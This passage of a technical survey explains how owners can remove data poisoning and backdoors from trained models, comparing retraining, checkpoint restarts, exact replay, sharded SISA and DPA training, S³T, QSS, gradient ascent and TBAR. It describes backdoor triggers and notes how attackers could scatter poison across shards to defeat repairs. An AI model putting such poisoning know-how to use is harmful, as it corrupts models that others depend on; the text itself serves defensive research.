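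Retraining gave the highest accuracy of the methods tested when the forget set contained all 500 poisoned images, but it brought no improvement when the set contained less than 80% of them. An owner who found 350 of the images and retrained the model from scratch would still have had a working backdoor.

Finding 80% of the poisoned images leaves 100 in the training data. Goel and colleagues also ran the experiment with only 0.2% of the data poisoned (100 images in total) and report similar trends. That implies that 100 images were enough to plant the backdoor, so it is unsurprising that the 100 left after cleaning could plant it again during retraining. This also fits the finding that a small, nearly constant number of documents can be enough to poison a language model.

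Missed examples did less harm to retraining in a second test, which had no trigger. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and of half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100. The retrained models improved steadily as the forget set grew, probably because the correctly labelled images contradict the swapped ones, so each mislabelled image the owner removes moves the model towards the right answer. Clean images do not contradict the backdoor in this way because they lack the white pixels.

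Performance on clean data again did not show whether poison remained. In the backdoor test, the poisoned model scored 90.52% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and retraining raised this by an average of 0.75 percentage points. The score after retraining hardly depended on how much of the poison the researchers had removed.

On PCam, a medical dataset used to train classifiers to detect cancer in scans of lymph tissue, retraining also performed poorly until the forget set contained most of the poison.

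Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the other methods, could remove the backdoor after Goel and colleagues had identified just 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data. This weakens the link between trigger and label, even if the remaining data still contains poison. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by almost nine percentage points and brought no improvement in the swapped-label test. So an incomplete forget set can be enough to remove some kinds of poisoning, though not by retraining.

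The owner could also use the known poison to look for more. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible if the known sample is small, the data has many dimensions and the alteration is hard to detect. In their experiments, the owner has at most 500 known poisoned images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. That is probably enough to find white pixels in a fixed corner easily, but an attacker could choose a far less visible alteration.

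Their test was easier for the owner than a real search because the forget set contained no clean images and its poisoned images were a random sample. A real detector finds the most conspicuous examples first and may systematically miss one part of an attack. Both manipulations were also simple, and neither was designed to survive retraining, so an owner cannot rely on the 80% threshold elsewhere. In the code-completion test by Gao and colleagues, for example, an incomplete clean-up weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it.

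Later studies have mostly tried to improve on retraining when the forget set is incomplete. *Potion* (2024) proposes one method for this. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, RELOAD, which resets the parameters it links most closely to the forget set and then trains the model further on the retain set. The paper reruns the Goel benchmark with retraining as one of the baselines. It reports that the baselines often struggled when little of the poison was known, while RELOAD reached high accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images with only 10% of the poison identified.

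This success is surprising because that last step uses data that still contains the other 90% of the poison. The result also comes from small image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, RELOAD did worse against the backdoor than Bad Teacher, a method that Goel and colleagues had found performed poorly. In both studies, some methods beat retraining when poison remained, but the studies differ on which ones.

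Thota and Nilizadeh report that gradient ascent unlearning recovered more of a summarization model's original behaviour than exact retraining. One possible explanation is that their detector missed some of the poison. A retrained model would learn the missed examples again, while gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the detected examples, might also weaken what the model had learned from similar ones.

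### What retraining costs at three scales

Computing time is rarely an obstacle to retraining small models. Retraining took Goel and colleagues an average of 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with under two minutes for Selective Synaptic Dampening. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah, 2025), a short training run on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters took 53 minutes on one data-centre processor. Thota and Nilizadeh report that their own repair takes a quarter to a sixth of the computing time of full retraining, but for runs this small the saving may be only minutes or hours.

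The cost of larger runs can be estimated with a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table below assumes processors that each complete 400 trillion useful operations per second and rent for $2.50 an hour. The developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so the last row assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. All four rows are illustrative calculations, not reported costs.

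| Training run | Operations | Processor-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, three times over | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 | about $1 |
| Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter research model on 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $35,000 |
| Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter open model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.25 million |
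| Pretraining a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $870 million |

The first and third rows describe a model of the same size, but pretraining it takes a million times as much computation as fine-tuning it. An owner can repeat the fine-tuning run several times with different forget sets and keep the best result. If the clean-up turned out to be incomplete, pretraining a frontier-scale model a second time would take as much computation as the first attempt. Even with 100,000 processors, each attempt would take almost five months, and during that time the owner would have to withdraw the poisoned model or keep it in use with other safeguards.

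Real costs are higher than these figures because hardware fails, processors wait for data and staff have to supervise the run. The table also leaves out the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which the owner would have to repeat.

### Why the poisoned stage matters

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. To repair the model by retraining, the owner has to return to the last parameters from before it was trained on poisoned data and repeat all later training on the cleaned data.

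If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the owner can reload the base model, remove the poisoned examples from the fine-tuning set and fine-tune again. The base model serves as a clean checkpoint because it was never trained on the fine-tuning data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's open model can also do this, since it can download the base model again and doesn't need the pretraining data. The repair is exact for the fine-tuning poison but does not remove any poison already in the base model.

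If the pretraining data was poisoned, repeating only the fine-tuning starts from a base model whose parameters already contain the attack. Clean fine-tuning may weaken the planted behaviour, but Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survive it.

An exact repair means repeating the affected part of pretraining and then all the later stages. Most companies that build on an open model cannot do this because they have no copy of the pretraining corpus and could not afford the computation. They can instead wait for the original developer to publish a repaired model, switch to a different base model or use one of the approximate remedies.

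An owner who doesn't know which stage introduced the attack can first test the base model with the same trigger. If the base model shows the behaviour, redoing the fine-tuning is unlikely to remove it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a base model may respond to prompts so differently from an assistant that the behaviour doesn't appear in the test.

### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

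The owner may not have to repeat the poisoned stage from its beginning. If the first poisoned example entered training after 60% of the run, a checkpoint saved just before that point is still clean, and restarting from it saves about 60% of the computation. To do this, the owner needs regular checkpoints from the original run, the optimizer's saved state for each one, and a record of when the training program used each example.

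How much this saves depends almost entirely on where the first poisoned example falls. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poison over the whole run. Suppose k poisoned examples are scattered evenly at random over a single pass through the data. They divide the run into k + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first example and the one after the last. All the stretches have the same expected length, so the expected position of the first poisoned example is:

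1 / (k + 1) of the way through the run

Even with a checkpoint saved just before the first poisoned example, the owner must repeat k / (k + 1) of the run on average, where k is the number of poisoned examples. Abdullah derives the same result for deletion requests.

| Poisoned examples | Expected position of the first | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
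| 250 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 1,013 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues were shuffled randomly into the training data, the owner would have to repeat about 99.6% of the run on average. In their 13-billion-parameter model's run of 260 billion tokens, the first planted document would appear after about one billion tokens on average. The owner would rarely avoid repeating more than 2% of the run, since the chance that all 250 documents fall in the last 98% is below 1%.

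Training for several passes increases the share of the run that the owner has to repeat, because every poisoned example appears in the first pass. With one poisoned example, the owner repeats an average of 90% of a five-pass run, compared with 50% of a single-pass run.

Restarting from a checkpoint saves much more work if the poison is concentrated near the end of training. For example, if a developer added a new dataset for the last tenth of pretraining and later found that an attacker had altered it, a checkpoint from just before the addition would save 90% of the work. False alarms can cancel this saving, because a single wrongly flagged example from early in the run moves the restart back to that point. The earliest flagged examples are therefore worth checking by hand before choosing a checkpoint.

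An owner who doesn't need the exact guarantee might restart from a later checkpoint. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered evenly through the training data, a checkpoint from 20% of the way through the run would have been trained on about 50 of them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. Restarting from the 20% checkpoint without the remaining poisoned documents might therefore remove the attack and save a fifth of the computation. This is only an inference from their results, and the repair could fail against an attack that needs fewer examples.

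### Replaying a training run exactly

Ordinary retraining from scratch produces a model free of the poison's influence, but not the model that the original run would have produced without the poison. Removing examples moves the later ones into different batches and changes the random numbers used with them. If the repaired model behaves differently, the owner cannot tell whether the cause is the removal of the poison or the change in batches and random numbers.

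Abdullah built a system that keeps the arrangement fixed. During the original run, it records the following for each microbatch, the small group of examples that the processor handles at once:

- which examples it contained, and in what order;
- the seed for its random numbers;
- the learning rate;
- which parameter update it contributed to, and whether it was the last microbatch before that update.

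The owner also has to keep checkpoints that include the optimizer's state and use the same software and type of hardware for the replay. Even the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the rounding, and small differences would spread through the rest of the run.

To remove a forget set, the system loads the latest checkpoint from before the first affected update. It then follows the recorded plan but replaces each forgotten example with a dummy text with zero weight, so every other example stays in its original place. The training program must add up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing an example from an average would reduce the divisor and give the others more weight. The system skips any update that contains only forgotten examples, because some optimizers change the parameters even when the gradient is zero.

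Abdullah checked the system against separate runs that followed the same plan but gave the forgotten examples zero weight. For Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, he removed a random 5% of the examples (1,013 of 20,256). The replay matched the separate run in all 2,775,208,960 parameters and in the optimizer's state. It also matched exactly for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with four different forget sets, and for Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of 4,000 examples removed.

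Two simpler procedures gave different models for the 160-million-parameter Pythia. One dropped the forgotten examples from their batches, and the other also repacked the remaining examples into full batches. Abdullah does not treat these models as worse. The differences show that training without the forget set has no single correct result. An owner repairing a poisoned model can accept any of the three, because each removes the forget set's contribution to training. Exact replay also lets the owner check that nothing else changed.

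The evidence for exact replay is still limited. All the tests continued training existing models on a single processor, whereas large pretraining runs use thousands, which makes exact repetition much harder. The separate runs also shared most of their code with the replay system, so the same bug could have affected both without causing a mismatch. The forget sets consisted of ordinary examples, and Abdullah did not test whether a replay removes a backdoor. An owner also cannot apply the method to a model whose original run did not keep these records.

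The records take up little space. For Pythia 2.8B, they came to 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of the starting checkpoint. Checkpoints take up most of the storage, and the owner has to keep more of them to be able to restart shortly before any given example.

The computing time depends on where in the run the forgotten examples are, as it does for an ordinary restart. In the tests on the smaller Pythia model, the system saved a checkpoint every 250 updates in a run of 1,266. Removing 203 examples from late in the run meant repeating 40.8% of the updates, and removing 203 from the middle meant repeating 80.3%. Removing 20 examples from near the beginning meant repeating the whole run, as did removing the random 5%. With Pythia 2.8B, the first of the 1,013 randomly chosen examples affected update 2, so the replay had to start from the beginning. It took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183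 for the original run.

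## Retraining only the affected shards

Restarting from a checkpoint saves little work when the poison is scattered through the data, because the owner must repeat all the training after the first poisoned example. Sharded retraining divides the data among several separately trained models from the start, with each example going to only one model, so the owner can retrain only the models that were trained on poisoned examples.

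### How SISA training works

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced the standard version of this idea so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It has four steps:

1. The owner divides the data at random into S shards, so that each example belongs to exactly one of them.
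2. The training program trains one model on each shard and never passes gradients or parameters between the models.
3. Each shard is itself made up of R slices. The program trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves another, and carries on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To classify a new input, all S models make a prediction, and the class with the most votes wins.

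To remove an example, the owner finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added to training, and retrains that shard's model from there without the example. This is exact unlearning because the other models never saw the example and the retrained model starts from parameters the example had not influenced.

Combining the shard models' predictions by a simple vote needs no extra training. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried a controller model that learned how much weight to give each shard's model. It improved accuracy only modestly, and the owner might have to retrain it too after a deletion.

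SISA also needs a lot of storage, because the owner has to keep a checkpoint for every slice. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 1,000 checkpoints of 14 GB, or 14 TB in total. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that disk space is much cheaper than processor time and that developers already save checkpoints regularly.

### How much work one deletion saves

Retraining one of S equally large models takes 1/S of the work of retraining them all, so sharding alone makes a single deletion S times faster. Slicing can save more. If training on one slice takes one unit of work, the stage that uses i slices takes i units, and the whole shard takes:

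1 + 2 + … + R = R(R + 1)/2

In the best case, the example is in the last slice and the owner repeats only the final stage, which takes R units. Dividing the total by R gives a saving of (R + 1)/2, and multiplying by the saving from sharding gives:

best-case speed-up = (R + 1)S/2

For 20 shards of 50 slices, this comes to 510. The saving is usually far smaller, because an example in an early slice forces the owner to repeat most of the stages. With four slices, the work looks like this:

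| Slice containing the example | Stages to repeat | Units of work | Speed-up from slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.50 |

The average deletion takes 7.5 of the 10 units of work, a speed-up of 1.33 times. Bourtoule and colleagues show that the average work never falls below two-thirds of the total, however many slices the owner uses, so slicing makes the average deletion at most 1.5 times faster. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion is therefore about 30 times faster on average.

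### Measured speed-ups and accuracy

Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each, removed a small batch of examples at once, and measured the speed-up over full retraining. Purchase contains shopping records, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Speed-up | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
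|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 | less than 2 |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 | less than 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses. Each of the 20 models is trained on only about 64 images of each ImageNet class, compared with about 1,280 for a single model trained on everything. Counting votes also discards each model's second and third guesses. When the researchers averaged the models' predicted probabilities instead, the average top-5 loss on ImageNet fell from 16.14 points to 11.77.

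Transfer learning, which adapts an already trained model to a new task, recovered much more of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a model trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 using ten shards. Compared with a single adapted model, the sharded version lost about four points in ordinary accuracy and less than one in top-5 accuracy. The models no longer had to learn basic visual features from a tenth of the data. However, retraining a shard, like any repair to fine-tuning data, would not remove poison already in the ImageNet model.

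Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) found in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* that using even 200 shards reduced accuracy only slightly when the sharded models were small classifiers working on fixed features. On SST-2, a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, going from five shards to 200 lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6% and cut the time to retrain one shard from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds.

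### Why scattered poison is a hard case

Bourtoule and colleagues say they do not consider poisoning, because SISA's guarantee is stricter than a poisoning repair needs. The owner of a poisoned model wants to undo the damage and does not have to prove that no influence remains. A more practical difficulty is that attackers plant many examples, which random sharding spreads across the shards.

The chance that one poisoned example misses a given shard is 1 − 1/S. The chance that all K poisoned examples miss it is (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of shards that contain poison is:

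S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

| Poisoned examples | Shards hit out of 10 | Shards hit out of 20 | Shards hit out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 39.5 |
| 250 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 91.9 |

With ten shards, removing 50 scattered examples means retraining practically everything. The formula also explains most of the differences between the measured speed-ups. For 20 shards, it predicts that sharding alone makes removing 4, 8, 18 and 39 examples about 5.4, 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 times faster, respectively. Slicing contributes the rest of the measured speed-up.

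Slicing also stops helping when the poisoned examples are spread across shards. If an attacker scatters 250 examples over ten shards, each shard gets about 25, and the owner has to restart each shard's model from before its earliest poisoned example. That point is nearly always close to the start of training, for the same reason as in an unsharded run. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA lost its advantage once the number of removed examples exceeded about three times the number of shards. More shards would raise this limit, but in their tests, using more than 20 lowered accuracy by more than five points even on the simple tasks.

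When every shard contains poison, sharding saves little or no retraining time. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports that updating every shard took about as long as retraining a single model on all the data. The owner has still accepted lower accuracy and has to run S models for every input.

Sharding works much better if the poison comes from one source and the model owner has kept that source's data together. If all 250 examples came from one downloaded dataset, and the owner had put it in a single shard, only one model in ten would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related arrangement, grouping SVHN images by how likely their owners were to request deletion. This reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A model owner worried about poisoning could instead group examples by contractor, website or upload date,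 and put the least trusted sources in a few shards.

Grouping by source also helps when the forget set is incomplete. The owner can discard everything from the suspect source, including poison the detector missed, and lose only that source's clean examples. The owner can also drop the affected model from the vote immediately and keep using the others while a replacement trains.

A shard filled from one source may lack whole classes or kinds of example, which makes its model weaker. An attacker can also use many sources, as in the comment-posting attack that Graf and colleagues describe. Some tests of SISA assume that the poison is confined to few shards. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) trained four shard models, confined the poison to one and rolled back only that one, so its experiment does not measure what happens when poison reaches all four.

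### How voting protects the model before any repair

A vote can also stop poison from changing the combined prediction. If an attacker controls three of 20 models and the other 17 agree on the right answer, the attack fails even if nobody detects it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this observation to provide a guarantee for individual predictions.

DPA assigns each training example to one of k partitions using a hash function, which turns the example into a number by a fixed rule. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. An example's partition depends only on that example, so adding poison elsewhere cannot move it. DPA also sorts each partition before training and fixes the random seed, so the same partition always produces the same model. Adding or removing one training example can therefore change only one model and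 its vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 33 votes for truck, 15 for frog and two for other classes. The worst an added example can do is turn one truck vote into a frog vote, which narrows the lead by two. After eight such changes, truck still wins by 25 votes to 23. A ninth would produce a 24–24 tie, and DPA settles ties in favour of the class that comes first in its numbering. If frog comes before truck, the certificate for this photograph is eight. In general, it is:

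certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the owner uses whichever rival gives the smallest result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the original and adding a new version, which may land in a different partition. The certificate of eight therefore covers eight added images or four altered ones.

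The owner can calculate certificates from a training set that may already contain poison. In the example, if the attacker added at most eight images, a model trained on the clean data would also have answered "truck". That answer may still be wrong, and the owner usually does not know how many examples the attacker added. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors whose triggers work only because the attacker poisoned the training data.

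On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10. A variant of the method does much better when the attacker can change labels but not images. Each of its models learns from all the images without their labels, and uses labels only from its own partition. The variant certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

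Larger guarantees need more models, each trained on less data. Certifying a prediction against 250 added examples requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. Splitting CIFAR-10 among that many models leaves each with 100 training images or fewer. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

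Sharding might weaken some backdoors in a way that the certificate does not cover. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor but 100 did not. Scattering 250 documents over ten shards would leave each model with about 25, probably too few to learn the attack. This is an inference from experiments on unsharded models, and an attacker who knew about the shards could plant ten times as many documents.

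### A test on corrupted sensor data

*A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared SISA with full retraining for a model trained on data that faulty sensors had corrupted. The researchers simulated 48 short-circuit conditions in a wind turbine's electrical transformer and trained a model to identify which of six windings had the fault. They then added electromagnetic interference to the current measurements for one condition.

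| Arrangement | Accuracy with corrupted data | Accuracy after repair | Retraining time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, full retraining | 97.46% | 99.78% | 445.4 s | 1 |
| Two shards | 95.69% | 99.05% | 221.8 s | 2.01 |
| Four shards | 79.30% | 84.39% | 112.2 s | 3.97 |

Using two shards halved the retraining time and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Liu and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as full retraining and a speed-up of up to 3.97 times, but no single arrangement achieved both. With four shards, the repaired system was 13 points less accurate than the single model before repair. They attribute this to the small number of fault conditions, which left each of the four models with too little variety in its training data.

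With two shards, they also corrupted six conditions, one for each winding. Removing those conditions raised average accuracy from about 87% to more than 97% for both SISA and full retraining.

The set-up favoured SISA. Liu and colleagues put faults of similar severity in the same shard because they expected interference at one wind farm to affect similar cases, and in the timed comparison only one shard was corrupted. The measured speed-ups are therefore almost exactly equal to the number of shards. The corruption was also accidental, so the study shows that SISA can recover lost accuracy but does not test it against a backdoor or an attacker who spreads the poison across shards.

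### Versions for language models

A sharded language model takes a lot of compute to use as well as to train. Every prompt has to go through all the models, so the compute needed to answer it grows in proportion to the number of shards (*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, 2024). *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because of this extra compute, the storage needed for checkpoints, and the compute needed for retraining. Voting is also awkward for generated text, since two good answers rarely match word for word. The owner would have to combine the models' probabilities for each next word instead.

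Most adaptations therefore leave the pretrained model unchanged and shard only the fine-tuning data. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) describes two ways to do this. One trains only a few new layers on top of the frozen model, which takes less compute but is less accurate than fine-tuning the whole model. The other adds small trainable modules, called adapters, inside the network to recover some of that accuracy. Adapters amount to about 1% to 5% of the model's parameters, and the checkpoints shrink in proportion. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 checkpoints, storage would fall from 14 TB to between 140 and 700 GB.

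Adapter Partition and Aggregation, a method for language models that recommend products, also trains a separate adapter on each shard, but combines them so that the model runs as fast as before. According to *DP2Unlearning*, the method uses a lot of memory, scales poorly to large datasets and does not generalise well to other tasks.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S³T, a method that removes the need to retrain immediately after a deletion. S³T splits the fine-tuning data into shards and slices, as SISA does, but links each slice to particular layers of the network. It first trains LoRA matrices in the final layer on slice 1. It then freezes those and trains the matrices in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on until it has used every slice.

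If the owner of a model trained with S³T finds poison in slice 3 of 5, the matrices trained on slices 1 and 2 are still clean. The owner can switch off the matrices trained on slices 3 to 5 and keep using the model right away, although it loses what it learned from those slices. S³T needs only one saved copy of the matrices for each shard, while SISA needs a checkpoint for every slice.

Poison in slice 1 would make all the matrices unusable. To guard against this, S³T trains several versions of each shard's model before deployment, with the slices in different orders. For four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. If slice 1 turns out to be poisoned, the owner switches to the version in which it came last and loses only that version's final stage. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that an owner never needs more orders than there are slices. But training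 all these versions multiplies the fine-tuning work, and storing them uses up the space that S³T had saved.

In tests on models with 86 million to 13 billion parameters, S³T reportedly handled more deletions and performed better than earlier exact methods. It suits poison that sits in one or two slices. If an attacker has scattered examples through every slice of every shard, no ordering of the slices leaves any clean matrices, and the owner has to fine-tune again from the base model.

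### Replacing retraining with subtraction

Tavory and colleagues, who work at Meta, avoid most retraining by storing much of what a classifier learns as simple totals. Their method is called Quantized Sufficient Statistics, or QSS. An existing encoder first turns every input into a list of numbers. The system then works as follows:

1. A small random sample of the training data, 0.5% in the main tests, trains a base model. The system also divides the inputs into bins of similar items.
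2. For each bin, the system stores the number of training examples in it and the sum of the base model's errors on them.
3. To make a prediction, it takes the base model's output and adds a correction based on the average error in the input's bin.
4. To remove an example, it subtracts that example's error from the sum and one from the count.

Suppose a bin contains ten examples whose errors add up to 3.0, an average of 0.3, and one of them is poisoned, with an error of 2.1. Subtracting that error leaves 0.9 over nine examples, an average of 0.1. Adding up the nine clean examples from scratch would give the same result, so the removal is exact. The real system uses several levels of bins, each correcting the errors left by the previous level, and keeps extra counts to update the later levels without going back to the data.

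These totals took up between 1 MB and 51 MB in the cases Tavory and colleagues list, with ImageNet the largest. If a deleted example belongs to the 0.5% sample, subtraction is not enough, and the owner has to retrain the base model and rebuild the totals, which requires the remaining training data.

Tavory and colleagues compared QSS with SISA on 15 classification tasks, using five shards. They grouped together 13 of the tasks, each with at most 17 classes. In that group, QSS was more accurate than SISA on four tasks and at most two points less accurate on another seven. Deletions were on average 4 to 483 times faster with QSS, including the occasional rebuild. On Jigsaw, which has 1.4 million online comments, QSS took 0.2 seconds and SISA took 109. But QSS was 15.6 points less accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 10.7 points less accurate on Covertype, which classifies forest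 cover.

These figures are for QSS-L, which removes an example's label but not the unlabelled input's influence on how the system draws the bins. This is enough for a repair if the attacker changed only labels. After a backdoor attack, it would remove the link between trigger and label, but images with the trigger would still influence the bins. A stricter version, QSS-E, also removes the input's influence, but it was less accurate than QSS-L on every task, by a median of 5.27 points.

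Scattered poison is less of a problem for QSS than for SISA, because its effect depends on whether any poisoned examples belong to the 0.5% sample, not on which bins they fall in. The chance that at least one does is 22% for 50 randomly placed examples and 71% for 250. Tavory and colleagues suggest keeping several copies of the system with different samples, so that the owner can use one while rebuilding another. They state that with three copies, the chance of losing all three exceeds 1% only after more than 1,300 simultaneous deletions. But their formula, (1 − 0.995^B)³ for B deletions, passes 1% at 49 deletions and gives 36% at 250.

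The time a rebuild takes varies widely. Rebuilding took 44 seconds for Jigsaw, less than SISA needed to retrain a single shard. For KDD Cup, a set of network connection records, it took almost 40 minutes, while SISA could have retrained all five of its shards in about 13 minutes.

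## Undoing identified examples without retraining

Sharding has to be in place before the attack. An owner with one ordinary model and a list of suspect examples can instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained parameters until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. This imitates the result of retraining but does not guarantee that the examples' influence is gone. The owner can train against the suspect examples (the forget set), train further on the remaining data (the retain set), do both at once, or retrain only some of the layers.

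### Gradient ascent

Training lowers the loss on each example, so the most direct way to reverse it is to raise the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent unlearning takes an ordinary training step with the sign flipped:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × average gradient over the forget set

According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the earliest version stored the training updates so that the owner could later reverse those that involved the examples to be forgotten. This takes far too much memory for a large model. The usual version computes gradients at the current parameters, so the owner needs only the finished model and the forget set. It also takes very little compute. If the original training made 100 passes over 50,000 images, it computed 5 million gradients. Ten passes of ascent over 750 poisoned images compute 7,500 gradients, or 0.15% of that.

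Gradient ascent is dangerous because the loss has no upper limit. If a classifier gives the attacker's label probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the label's score (the number the network computes before converting scores to probabilities) has size 1 − p. For a poisoned example the model has learned well, p might be 0.999, so the gradient starts at 0.001. It is 500 times larger by the time p has fallen to 0.5, and it approaches 1 as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore speeds up as it succeeds, whereas ordinary training slows down, and nothing in the update rule makes it stop.

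Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, observed this all-or-nothing behaviour when they tried to use gradient ascent to make small CIFAR-10 classifiers forget unpoisoned images. They ran it with many settings and compared the results with retrained models. Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it.

Ascent also makes the model worse on retained examples that have something in common with the forget set. Suppose a poisoned image shows a truck with a white patch and is labelled "frog". Raising the loss on that image makes the model less likely to answer "frog" for it, but it does so by changing parameters that also help the model recognise real frogs.

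When the poison is correctly labelled, gradient ascent pushes the model in the wrong direction. In the truck-and-frog attack described earlier, the altered images are real frogs labelled "frog", and a model trained without the poison would classify most of them correctly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a random forget set of n examples, a retrained model's accuracy on the set differs from its test accuracy by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 750 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this probability is under 5%. A repair that makes the model fail on such examples has therefore moved it away from the retrained model.

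### Small steps and early stopping

Owners can limit the damage by using a low learning rate and checking the model often. After each short stretch of ascent, they measure the attack success rate on held-out triggered inputs and performance on clean ones. They stop when the attack no longer works or clean performance falls below a set minimum.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient ascent worked well when stopped early. The researchers planted backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by training it further on 500,000 image–caption pairs, some of them poisoned. They then ran gradient ascent on 1,500 new examples with the same trigger. When the trigger was a small patch, the attack success rate fell from 84.48% to 7.95%, while clean accuracy fell only from 61.69% to 59.89%. In a larger CLIP model,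 the attack success rate fell from 99.93% to zero and clean accuracy from 74.89% to 74.08%. One or two passes were enough, and clean accuracy often dropped sharply with further passes.

To use early stopping, the owner needs a signal for when to stop. A known trigger provides one, but many forget sets do not. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance what loss a properly repaired model should have on the forget set, and that different examples seem to need different amounts of ascent. When they tried to remove just ten random images, a few runs appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Picking the best run after seeing the final scores makes the method look more reliable than it is.

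They also constructed a simple logistic-regression problem in which no stopping time helps. The forgotten and retained examples were correlated. For some sizes of forget set, combining gradient ascent on the forgotten examples with descent on the retained ones moved the parameters away from the retrained solution from the first step, so leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

Abdelraheem and colleagues propose a steadier alternative, TBAR, which first trains the model further towards the attack. The owner fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered examples with the attacker's label and records how the parameters change. The owner then subtracts a multiple of that change from the original backdoored model:

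repaired parameters = backdoored parameters − α × (parameters after extra poisoning − backdoored parameters)

With TBAR, the only setting to choose at the repair stage is α, and the direction of the change stays fixed. For the patch trigger, TBAR cut the smaller CLIP model's attack success rate to 0.38%, with a clean accuracy of 59.28%. It also worked better than gradient ascent when the researchers replaced the true trigger with one reconstructed from the model. In the larger model, with a trigger blended across the whole image, ascent on the reconstructed trigger left the attack success rate at 99.93%, while TBAR reduced it to 1.20%.

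### Continued training and mixed methods

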